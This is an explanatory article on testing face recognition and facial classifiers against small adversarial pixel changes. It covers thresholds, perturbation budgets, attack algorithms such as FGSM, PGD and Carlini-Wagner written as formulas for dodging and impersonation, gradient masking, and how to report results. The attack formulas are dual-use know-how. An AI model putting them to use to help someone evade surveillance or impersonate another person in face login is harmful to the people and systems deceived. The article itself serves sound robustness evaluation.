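# Measuring the adversarial robustness of face recognition and facial classifiers under epsilon-bounded perturbations

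## How a face system decides, and what a bounded perturbation is

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. A facial classifier assigns a face to a category, such as an age group. Both can give wrong answers when someone changes an image's pixels in a carefully chosen way, often too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps giving the right answer under such changes. To measure it, researchers limit the size of the change, search for the most damaging change within that limit, and count the failures. The limit is called the perturbation budget and is written ε (epsilon).

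### From photograph to score

The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in the photograph. The deployed systems described in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) then locate five landmarks on the face and rotate, scale and shift the picture until those landmarks sit as close as possible to fixed positions in a standard template. This step is called alignment. The systems also crop the picture around the face. Detection, alignment, cropping and resizing together form the front end. Alignment matters even when nobody attacks the system. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that it raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential recogniser, from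 98.87% to 99.63%.

The front end outputs a small square image, often 112 × 112 pixels. A phone camera may take a picture of 3,000 × 4,000 pixels, but the recogniser works on a version too coarse to show skin pores.

The feature extractor is a neural network that turns this square into a list of numbers, the embedding (the National Academies and many vendors say "template"). Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) describe *ArcFace*, a widely used design that produces 512 numbers per face and rescales the list to length one, so every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. They train the network as a classifier that sorts photographs by person, with 85,000 people in one of their training sets. They add a penalty to the angle between each photograph's embedding and the centre of that person's cluster, which forces the network to place photographs of one person closer together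 than plain sorting would require. After training, they discard the sorting layer and keep the part that computes embeddings, which can then be used to compare two photographs of somebody who never appeared in the training data.

The comparator takes two embeddings of length one, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. If the similarity exceeds the match threshold, the system accepts the two images as the same person. It cannot require an exact match, as a password check can, because no two photographs of a face are identical.

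da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a critical essay that argues for abolishing the technology, puts numbers on the whole reduction. A surveillance scene of about two million pixel values yields five landmarks, an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, 512 numbers and finally one score.

### Verification, search and fixed labels

Face systems use these scores in two ways. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares two images and decides whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller's live image against a passport photo. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares one image, the probe, with a stored collection, the gallery, which might hold mugshots or driving licence photos. The search may return no match, one match or a list of candidates for a person to examine. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings in the police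 search software it tested: how many top matches to return, and how similar a gallery image must be to the probe to appear on the list.

A classifier instead has a fixed list of labels, computes a score for each and outputs the label with the highest score. The labels may be identities from a closed list, such as the employees of one office, or attributes such as age or sex. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) classes attribute systems as facial analysis because they do not identify anyone, but notes that vendors sometimes market them as face recognition. The US standards institute NIST has tested face recognition and facial analysis in separate programmes since 2023.

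A robustness figure for a closed-list identity classifier does not carry over to a verification system, even if both use the same network. A classifier labels a single image, and an attack succeeds if it changes the top label. A verification system compares the image with a reference image and applies a threshold, so the same altered photograph can match one reference image but not another.

### Match rates and the threshold

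Two rates describe how well a verification system does on ordinary images, and both depend on the threshold. The true match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it accepts.

Suppose a test has ten pairs of photographs. The five same-person pairs score 0.82, 0.71, 0.64, 0.48 and 0.35. The five different-person pairs score 0.41, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05.

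| Match threshold | Same-person pairs accepted | True match rate | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

A stricter threshold rejects more strangers but also more of the right people. No threshold in this example classifies every pair correctly, because the lowest same-person score (0.35) is below the highest different-person score (0.41).

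Real systems separate the two groups far better. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, for every demographic group, when a face or other biometric helps to log someone in. They also recommend that the system miss fewer than 5% of genuine users (a true match rate above 95%). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best performer in NIST's tests on 30 March 2026 missed one genuine match in 500 on pairs of mugshots, with the threshold set for one false match in a million.

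Search needs a stricter threshold than verification because each probe is compared with the whole gallery. If the gallery holds 1.6 million mugshots and the system makes one false match per million comparisons, a search for someone who is not in the gallery would return 1.6 wrong people on average. The Federation of American Scientists cites a NIST test with a gallery of that size in which the best system returned a wrong person in 0.3% of searches, which works out to roughly two false matches per billion comparisons.

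All these rates describe people who are not trying to fool the software. NIST's limit of one in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own face. The guidelines state that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation, and give this as one reason for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical device such as a phone or security key. A very low false match rate is therefore not evidence of adversarial robustness, which requires a separate test in which an attacker tries to fool the system.

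### The set of permitted images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model give a wrong output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep networks and named it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes are enough, and a fast way to compute them.

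To make "slightly" precise, write the image as a list x of n pixel values, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A colour image of 112 × 112 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each point, so n is 37,632. The attacker adds a list of changes δ, one per value, and the altered image is x + δ. The budget limits the size, or norm, of δ. Two norms dominate the literature:

ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

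ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. If one pixel value changes by 0.03, another changes by 0.04 and the rest don't change, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.05.

If an image had only two pixel values, each possible image would be a point on a plane. An ℓ∞ budget would permit the images in a square centred on the original, with sides of length 2ε, and an ℓ2 budget would permit those in a disc of radius ε with the same centre. With three pixel values, the square becomes a cube and the disc becomes a ball. With 37,632, the permitted images fill higher-dimensional versions of these shapes. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so any part of the shape outside that range is excluded.

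In so many dimensions, the two norms allow very different perturbations. Changing all 37,632 values by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.94. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives 0.5 under both norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 budget of 1.94 allows both. Readers can interpret a value of ε only if the study states the norm and the units.

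Goodfellow and colleagues explained that faint changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixel values. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every one that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then increases the sum, and the total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.01 and n = 37,632, the sum rises by about 3.8. If the attacker still changed each value by ε but picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and with weights of equal size the sum would typically shift by about 0.02.

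Szegedy and colleagues had already found the same gap with handwritten digits. Changes chosen to fool a network, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still got 51% of them right. Testing a face system on noisy or grainy photographs therefore gives little idea of how it will do against an attacker.

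### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker may attempt dodging or impersonation against a face recogniser. Dodging means altering an image so that it no longer matches other images of the same person, for example to evade surveillance. Impersonation means altering an image so that it matches a chosen other person, for example to get through a face login. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and other papers call it "evasion".

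Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a software library for testing face recognisers, write both goals as optimisation problems. Let f(x) be the embedding of the attacker's image x, and let r be the reference image that the system compares it with. The squared distance between the two embeddings is

D(x, r) = ‖f(x) − f(r)‖₂²

and the attacker solves one of these:

Dodging (x and r show the same person): choose δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε to make D(x + δ, r) as large as possible.

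Impersonation (x and r show different people): choose δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε to make D(x + δ, r) as small as possible.

An attack works when a small change to the pixels, within the budget, produces the large change in the embedding that the attacker wants.

For embeddings of length one, the distance D equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a larger distance means a lower similarity, and a threshold on one converts directly to the other. Yang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model, using a standard collection of news photographs. Converted to cosine similarity, the threshold was about 0.28 for their ArcFace model and 0.42 for FaceNet, so a similarity of 0.35 would count as a match for ArcFace but not for FaceNet.

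An attack that changes the distance succeeds only if the score crosses the threshold. In the example above, the same-person pair scored 0.48 and the different-person pair scored 0.33. At a threshold of 0.40, dodging must lower the first score by at least 0.08, and impersonation must raise the second by more than 0.07. Raising the threshold to 0.45 changes these amounts to 0.03 and 0.12, which makes dodging easier and impersonation harder even though the network is the same.

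The reference image also affects how far the similarity must fall. Yang and colleagues test dodging on pairs of different photographs of one person, where the similarity is already below 1 before the attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues, who study how people might protect photographs they post online, mainly compare each altered photograph with its own original, so the similarity starts at exactly 1 and has further to fall.

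In a one-to-many search, an attacker who wants to dodge must keep the right person's gallery image off the candidate list, and one who wants to impersonate someone must get that person's image onto it. An attack on a classifier is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its design, parameters and gradients. The gradient describes how the embedding distance changes with a tiny increase in each pixel value. The attacker can tell from it whether to raise or lower each value, and attack algorithms differ mainly in how they use the gradient.

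A transfer attack needs no such access. The attacker computes the altered image on other models, known as substitutes or surrogates, and then tries it on the target. Papers often call this a "black-box" attack, a term that covers any attack made without inside knowledge of the model. Parlayıcı and colleagues use a common version of the test with four recognition networks. They compute each perturbation on three of them, try it on the fourth, and average the results over the four possible targets.

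Transfer works because different networks share some weaknesses, but its success varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six digit classifiers and tested them on the other five. Every example fooled the model it was made for. Error rates on the other models ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models and the size of the change.

A white-box test estimates how much harm an attack can do within the perturbation budget, so it suits a cautious buyer or a system whose model might leak. A transfer test more closely reflects the position of an outsider attacking a commercial service, as Yang and colleagues point out. But its result depends on the substitute models the testers used, and a low success rate may mean only that those models did not resemble the target.

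## How a robustness figure is computed

To measure the robustness of a face recogniser, testers first choose a model, a match threshold, a set of test pairs, a norm and a budget ε. They then run an attack on every pair and count the pairs whose scores cross the threshold. The attack is the difficult step, because an image with 37,632 pixel values has far too many permitted variants to test them all. Testers have to search for a variant that moves the score across the threshold, and the search may miss it.

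### Four ways to search

White-box attacks use the gradient of the embedding distance, ∇D(x, r), which has one entry for each pixel value of the attacker's image x. Attacks on classifiers usually use label scores, which a recogniser does not produce. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote four standard attacks to use embedding distance instead. The formulas below are for dodging, where the attacker tries to increase the distance.

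The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇D(x, r))

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

x_adv = x + ε · ∇D(x, r) / ‖∇D(x, r)‖₂

For an image with two pixel values, a gradient of (0.8, −0.6) and ε = 0.01, the ℓ∞ step changes the values by +0.01 and −0.01, and the ℓ2 step changes them by +0.008 and −0.006. For impersonation, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

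Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that is right at the start of the step may be wrong halfway through.

The basic iterative method (BIM) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

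x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇D(x_t, r)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. Yang and colleagues use 20 steps with α = 1.5ε/20. With ε = 0.03, each step changes a pixel value by 0.00225, so 20 steps in the same direction would change it by 0.045 without clipping, which is more than ε.

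Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same algorithm, but usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and small object photographs, restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but these harmed the classifier's predictions by very similar amounts. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but accepted that the search could have missed a much more damaging image.

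In face tests, a random start is sometimes essential. Suppose the testers compare an altered photograph with its own original, so that x and r begin as the same image. The distance between them is then at its minimum, zero, so the gradient is also zero. FGSM and BIM would leave the photograph unchanged, and a careless tester could record this as perfect robustness.

The momentum iterative method adds a memory of earlier gradients:

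g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇D(x_t, r) / ‖∇D(x_t, r)‖₁

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1)))

The ℓ1 norm in the first line is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep (Yang and colleagues use 1). The method is mainly meant for transfer attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced it, compares computing an altered image to training a model. An altered image can fit the substitute model too closely and fail on the target, just as a model can fit its training data too closely and do badly on new data. Momentum helps in both cases. It doesn't help in this way when the attacker already has the target model, and in Yang and colleagues' white-box tests it needed slightly larger changes than BIM on all 15 undefended recognisers.

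The fourth attack comes from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who proposed it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) as a tool for testing defences, after using it to defeat a well-known one. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. In Yang and colleagues' version for faces, the attacker chooses the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(τ − D(x′, r), 0)

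where τ is the match threshold expressed as a distance. The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is a penalty that applies as long as the system still accepts the pair, and disappears once the distance reaches τ. If the constant c is too small, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged and fails, and if it is too large, the attack makes a bigger change than it needs, so the testers search for a good value. For impersonation the penalty becomes max(D(x′, r) − τ, 0).

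### Why the result is an upper bound

Suppose the smallest perturbation that would make a system reject a certain pair has size 0.010, and an attack finds one of size 0.018. This proves that the pair fails at a budget of 0.018. The pair also fails at 0.012, but the attack's result doesn't show this. An attack can therefore overestimate the minimum perturbation but never underestimate it. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the best possible attack's success rate.

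In *Research on The Security of Face Recognition Systems*, Ma (2025) attacked InceptionResnetV1, a face recognition network trained on the VGGFace2 dataset. The test images came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and were resized to 160 × 160 pixels. Accuracy was 97.70% on the unaltered images. With ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, accuracy fell to 42.45% under FGSM and 21.58% under PGD.

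Both attacks used the same model, images and budget, so the gap of 20.87 points comes entirely from the difference in search. FGSM alone would have given a robust accuracy about twice as high as the PGD figure. Like the FGSM figure, the PGD figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Ma does not give the number of steps, the step size or the match threshold, so readers cannot repeat the test exactly or tell whether a longer search would have lowered accuracy further.

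*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, warns against relying on FGSM alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong attack. It also recommends rerunning an iterated attack with twice as many steps. If the success rate rises, the first run had too few.

A robustness figure also depends on how the attack enforces its limits. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked classifiers of object photographs with a limit on the total change to an image, then added a cap on the change to any single pixel value. They compared applying the cap at every step of the attack with trimming the finished perturbation to fit it. Attacks that applied the cap at every step had success rates up to 88 percentage points higher, because the search could shift the change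 to other pixels.

One of their results shows that a search can miss damaging images. An attack on an image classifier succeeded on 63.50% of images without the cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every image that the cap allows is also allowed without it, so a perfect search would have succeeded at least as often without the cap. The cap happened to steer the algorithm towards damaging images that it had otherwise missed.

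### Masked gradients

A more serious error arises when the gradient is useless to the attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, even though the model may be just as easy to fool as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that one leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on this effect. They describe three causes and a way around each:

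- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the real system forwards to get its output, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some defences alter each image at random, for example by resizing it, so that a gradient computed once may be wrong the next time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
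- Some defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

With these methods, accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, was one of the two defences without masked gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on small photographs of objects at ε = 0.031.

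Masking also happens by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. After ordinary training, some were so confident that the computer rounded their confidence to 1 and the gradient to 0. In one network, all 1,000 test bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD. Giving the attack a different quantity to maximise solved the problem. A facial classifier with two labels and very high confidence could falsely appear robust for the same reason.

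Yang and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence for face recognisers. It looked effective under FGSM, where the median minimum perturbation for dodging was 2.46 in their ℓ2 units, compared with 0.73 to 1.53 for the 15 undefended models. But under the Carlini-Wagner attack the median was 0.75, within the undefended range of 0.54 to 0.85.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

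- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones.
- Attacks without access to the model do better than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds damaging images where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% even with an unlimited budget.

The last sign is easy to understand for faces. With no limit on the change, an attacker could impersonate someone by replacing the whole image with that person's reference photograph, which would match perfectly, so an attack that still fails with no limit is a bad attack.

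The list of five signs cannot serve as a pass-or-fail test, though researchers began to treat it as one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and found that the signs do not appear in every case. Finding any of them is good evidence that a test is faulty, but finding none is only weak evidence that the test is sound.

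Carlini and colleagues instead ask testers to build an adaptive attack, one designed to break the particular defence by someone who knows how it works. They also recommend transfer attacks and attacks that use only the model's outputs, since masked gradients do not hinder these in the same way. These attacks should normally do worse than a white-box attack, so if they do better, the white-box attack has a problem. Testers also need to try other attacks on an adversarially trained model, because it may have learned to resist only the one used in training.

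Adaptive attacks sometimes confirm that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. One seemed robust because it masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke it. Others, which rebuilt the image more realistically, lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. This is better evidence of robustness than a standard attack could give, although a future attack might still succeed.

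### From failures to percentages

After running the attack on every pair, testers can summarise the failures in several ways. Suppose a verification test has 1,000 pairs of photographs, each showing the same person twice. The system accepts 980 pairs when the images are clean and 392 after a dodging attack at a fixed ε. All 392 are among the 980, because an attacker who wants a rejection would leave an already rejected pair unchanged.

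| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean true match rate | 980 / 1,000 | 98.0% |
| Robust true match rate | 392 / 1,000 | 39.2% |
| Drop | 98.0 − 39.2 | 58.8 points |
| Attack success rate, among pairs accepted when clean | (980 − 392) / 980 | 60.0% |
| Attack success rate, among all pairs | (1,000 − 392) / 1,000 | 60.8% |

Robust accuracy is the share of test items that the system still gets right after the attacker has altered each one within the budget. When every test item is a pair of images of the same person, this share is the robust true match rate.

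The attack success rate has two common definitions. Shirian and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives the 60.0% in the table. Yang and colleagues divide by all pairs and count every wrong answer after the attack, which gives the 60.8%. Ma's success rates of 57.55% for FGSM and 78.42% for PGD are 100% minus the accuracy under attack, so they include the 2.3% of cases that the model got wrong without an attack. Excluding those cases, the rates would be about 56.6% and 77.9%.

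These differences are small because the clean error rates are small. If the system in the table had accepted only 850 clean pairs and the same 392 under attack, the success rate would be 53.9% by the first definition and still 60.8% by the second. A reader who saw only the 53.9% might think this system is more robust than the original, although it accepts just as many pairs under attack and fewer clean ones.

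For impersonation, the attack success rate is in effect a false match rate under attack. Suppose the same system is also tested on 1,000 pairs of different people and wrongly accepts 700 of them after the attack. Its robust accuracy over all 2,000 pairs is (392 + 300) / 2,000, or 34.6%. This single figure does not distinguish a system that locks people out from one that lets strangers in, so it is more useful to report the two rates separately.

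Testers who run several attacks should combine the results pair by pair. If one attack breaks 60 of 100 pairs, another breaks 50, and 30 pairs are broken by both, the two attacks together break 80, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the combined figure because a real attacker could try both methods on the same image.

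All these measures depend on one value of ε, whereas the minimum perturbation shows how large a change each pair can withstand. To calculate it, Yang and colleagues first find a budget at which the attack works, then narrow it down by binary search. If the attack succeeds at 0.016 and fails at 0.008, they try 0.012, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on for ten rounds. They report the median over all pairs.

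Suppose five pairs have minimum perturbations of 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.015 and 0.040. The median is 0.009, and it would stay the same if the last value were ten times larger. The five values also give the attack's success rate at any budget, which is 20% at ε = 0.005, 60% at 0.010 and 80% at 0.020. Plotting the success rate against ε gives a curve that summarises the whole test. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until it reaches 100%, which also reveals some faulty attacks.

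Some face recognition studies report how far the cosine similarity falls instead of how often it crosses the decision threshold. The size of the fall measures movement in the embedding, but not how many decisions change.

### Sampling error

A robustness test uses a limited number of pairs, and another set of pairs would have given a somewhat different result. If n independent pairs give a rate p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

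1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The robust true match rate of 39.2% on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about ±3.0 percentage points. A rate of 50% on 216 pairs has a margin of ±6.7 points.

The second case has the sample size of an actual face study, *StyleAT* (2026), which tests defences against attacks that alter a face's appearance rather than individual pixels. It used 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from a second collection. It estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of pairs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recording how much the accuracy varies. The uncertainty intervals for the two smallest budgets overlapped for all seven recognisers. At the next increase in budget, the intervals separated for only two. A small difference between neighbouring budgets in a test of this size may be due to chance.

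When two attacks run on the same pairs, the difference between them can be clear even if their separate intervals overlap, because the testers can look at the pairs on which the results differ. Suppose one attack breaks 108 of 216 pairs (50.0%) and another breaks 126 (58.3%), so that their intervals overlap. If the second attack broke 20 pairs that the first did not, and the first broke only 2 that the second did not, the difference of 8.3 points has a margin of about ±4.1 and is clearly above zero. Parlayıcı and colleagues report differences with intervals in this way, for example −37.7 points on one network, with an interval from −43.3 to −32.3.

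The simple formula for the margin of error is unreliable when attacks rarely succeed. If an attack fails in all 300 trials, p is 0 and the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true success rate were known to be zero. But an attack with a true success rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of failing in all 300 trials. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which is a hundred times the false match rate that NIST allows for face login.

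Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) studied this problem for ordinary face verification in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*. They also studied the problem of dependence between pairs. The formula assumes independent pairs, but face tests often use the same person or photograph many times. With 50 people and 5 photographs of each, the 250 photographs form 30,625 possible pairs that show different people. Each person appears in 1,225 of these pairs, so one person whose face resembles many others can noticeably raise the measured error rate.

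In a simulation of this size, Fogliato and colleagues compared two algorithms with the same true false match rate. Three of the six interval methods they tried could have led a reader to conclude that one algorithm was worse. They recommend the Wilson interval with a correction for repeated people and images. This interval remains sensible when the observed rate is close to zero. Their study did not involve attacks, but the same correction matters in a robustness test that uses each person in many pairs.

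A confidence interval accounts for the random choice of test pairs but not for the weakness of the attack. On the 6,000 pairs of the standard LFW test, an accuracy of 42.45% would have a margin of about ±1.3 points, and Ma's PGD result of 21.58% would lie far outside it. Using more test images makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error from a weak attack.

### A curve instead of one budget

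A single value of ε can also give a misleading ranking of models, because one model may do better against small changes and another against large ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose comparing models over the whole range of ε values. They tested 30 defended classifiers, but no face systems, using 1,000 images per test from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of object photographs.

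Scionis and colleagues start with a pool of seven attacks that, like Carlini and Wagner's, look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image. For each image, they keep the smallest change any of the attacks found. The model's robustness curve plots, for each ε, the share of images whose smallest change is larger than ε. It starts at clean accuracy and falls to zero. The researchers call the curve from the full pool the attack frontier, because no single attack in the pool lowers accuracy further at any ε.

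Running every attack takes a lot of computation, so they also built smaller combinations of attacks that stay close to the frontier. They measure computation in queries, each of which is either a forward pass through the model to get an output or a backward pass to get a gradient. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or extra running time for an attack already chosen, brings the largest improvement per query. They built combinations for limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image using 17 of the models, then tested them on the other 13.

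The baseline was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers uses. At 12,000 queries, the new combinations came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 models under the ℓ1 norm, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The advantage was smaller at the leaderboard's usual single budget. The combinations found more failures under ℓ2, where their robust accuracies were 1.5 points lower on average, but AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points under ℓ∞. The case for replacing AutoAttack is therefore weaker under ℓ∞, the norm that Ma's FGSM test used.

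The models' rankings changed considerably with the perturbation budget ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues define a Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest minimum perturbation that any model in the comparison achieved. These values describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one, and its curve is the defence frontier. The index is

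DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the defence frontier)

The area under a robustness curve equals the average minimum perturbation, so the DOI can be computed from these averages. Suppose model A has minimum perturbations of 0.02 and 0.06 on two images, for an average of 0.040, and model B has 0.05 and 0.04, for an average of 0.045. The frontier takes the larger value for each image, 0.05 and 0.06, and averages 0.055. Dividing each model's average by the frontier's gives a DOI of 73% for A and 82% for B. Although B has the higher DOI, only A still classifies an image correctly at ε = 0.055.

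In the real comparison, the ranking of two CIFAR-10 models also depended on the budget. Under AutoAttack at its usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first model had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and the second 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the second model had a slightly higher DOI over the whole curve, at 60.4% against 59.5%. Rankings also changed with the norm. The model with the highest DOI under ℓ∞ (87.7%) ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2 (54.2%).

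The DOI also has weaknesses. It depends on which models are compared, so adding a more robust model can lower the other models' scores. Because it uses an average, a few images that withstand very large changes can raise it, though they would barely affect a median. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so a model with masked gradients could score higher than its robustness warrants, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. They also advise anyone choosing between two models to look at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use, which depends on what budget a realistic attacker would have.

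## How the choice of budget sets the reported accuracy drop

Researchers can report a small or a large accuracy drop for the same model, depending on the ε they choose. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) used AutoAttack at four ℓ∞ budgets against classifiers of small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). The table shows the accuracy of one network design after ordinary and adversarial training.

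| Training | Clean images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 74.39% | 68.33% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |

The adversarially trained network lost 6 points of accuracy at a budget of 1/255 and 46 points at 8/255. The ordinary network lost 53 points at 1/255. A reader who saw only the 46-point and 53-point drops, without the budgets, would think the two networks were about equally robust, although the 46-point drop required a budget eight times as large.

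Comparisons between datasets can also mislead when the budgets differ. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) tests a version of FGSM on two classifiers, one that sorts face photographs into men and women and one that tells cats from dogs. Their accuracy on clean images was similar, at 97% and 98%. Under attack, the face classifier got 69% of images wrong and the pet classifier 98%. But ε was 0.2 for the faces and 0.01 for the pets, a budget one-twentieth the size, so the difference in robustness is much larger than the error rates suggest.

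### Units

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Some researchers keep this scale and write ε = 8. Others divide by 255, which gives a scale from 0 to 1, or subtract 127.5 and then divide by 127.5, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. Three of the recognisers that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested take their input on the last of these scales. The same change has a different ε on each:

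| Brightness steps out of 255 | ε on a 0 to 1 scale | ε on a −1 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 25.5 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 51 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

An ε of 0.063 could therefore mean 8/255 or 16/255. The ε of 0.2 that Mollard and colleagues used for faces is 51/255, a fifth of the full pixel range.

Some software instead standardises images by subtracting the dataset's average pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports that FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered accuracy by 20 to 29 points on four image datasets. Chowdhury divided the grey images by 255 but standardised the colour ones, and does not specify on which scale the attack added 0.1. The change would be 25.5/255 on a 0 to 1 scale, but only 0.025, or about 6/255, on a standardised scale with a standard deviation of 0.25.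 The 29-point drop on CIFAR-10 could therefore have come from either budget.

Storing pixel values as whole numbers also puts a lower limit on ε. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) left budgets below 1/255 out of a viewing test because rounding would have removed the change. The limit applies to an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file, but not to one who can feed numbers directly into the network.

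### Norms and image size

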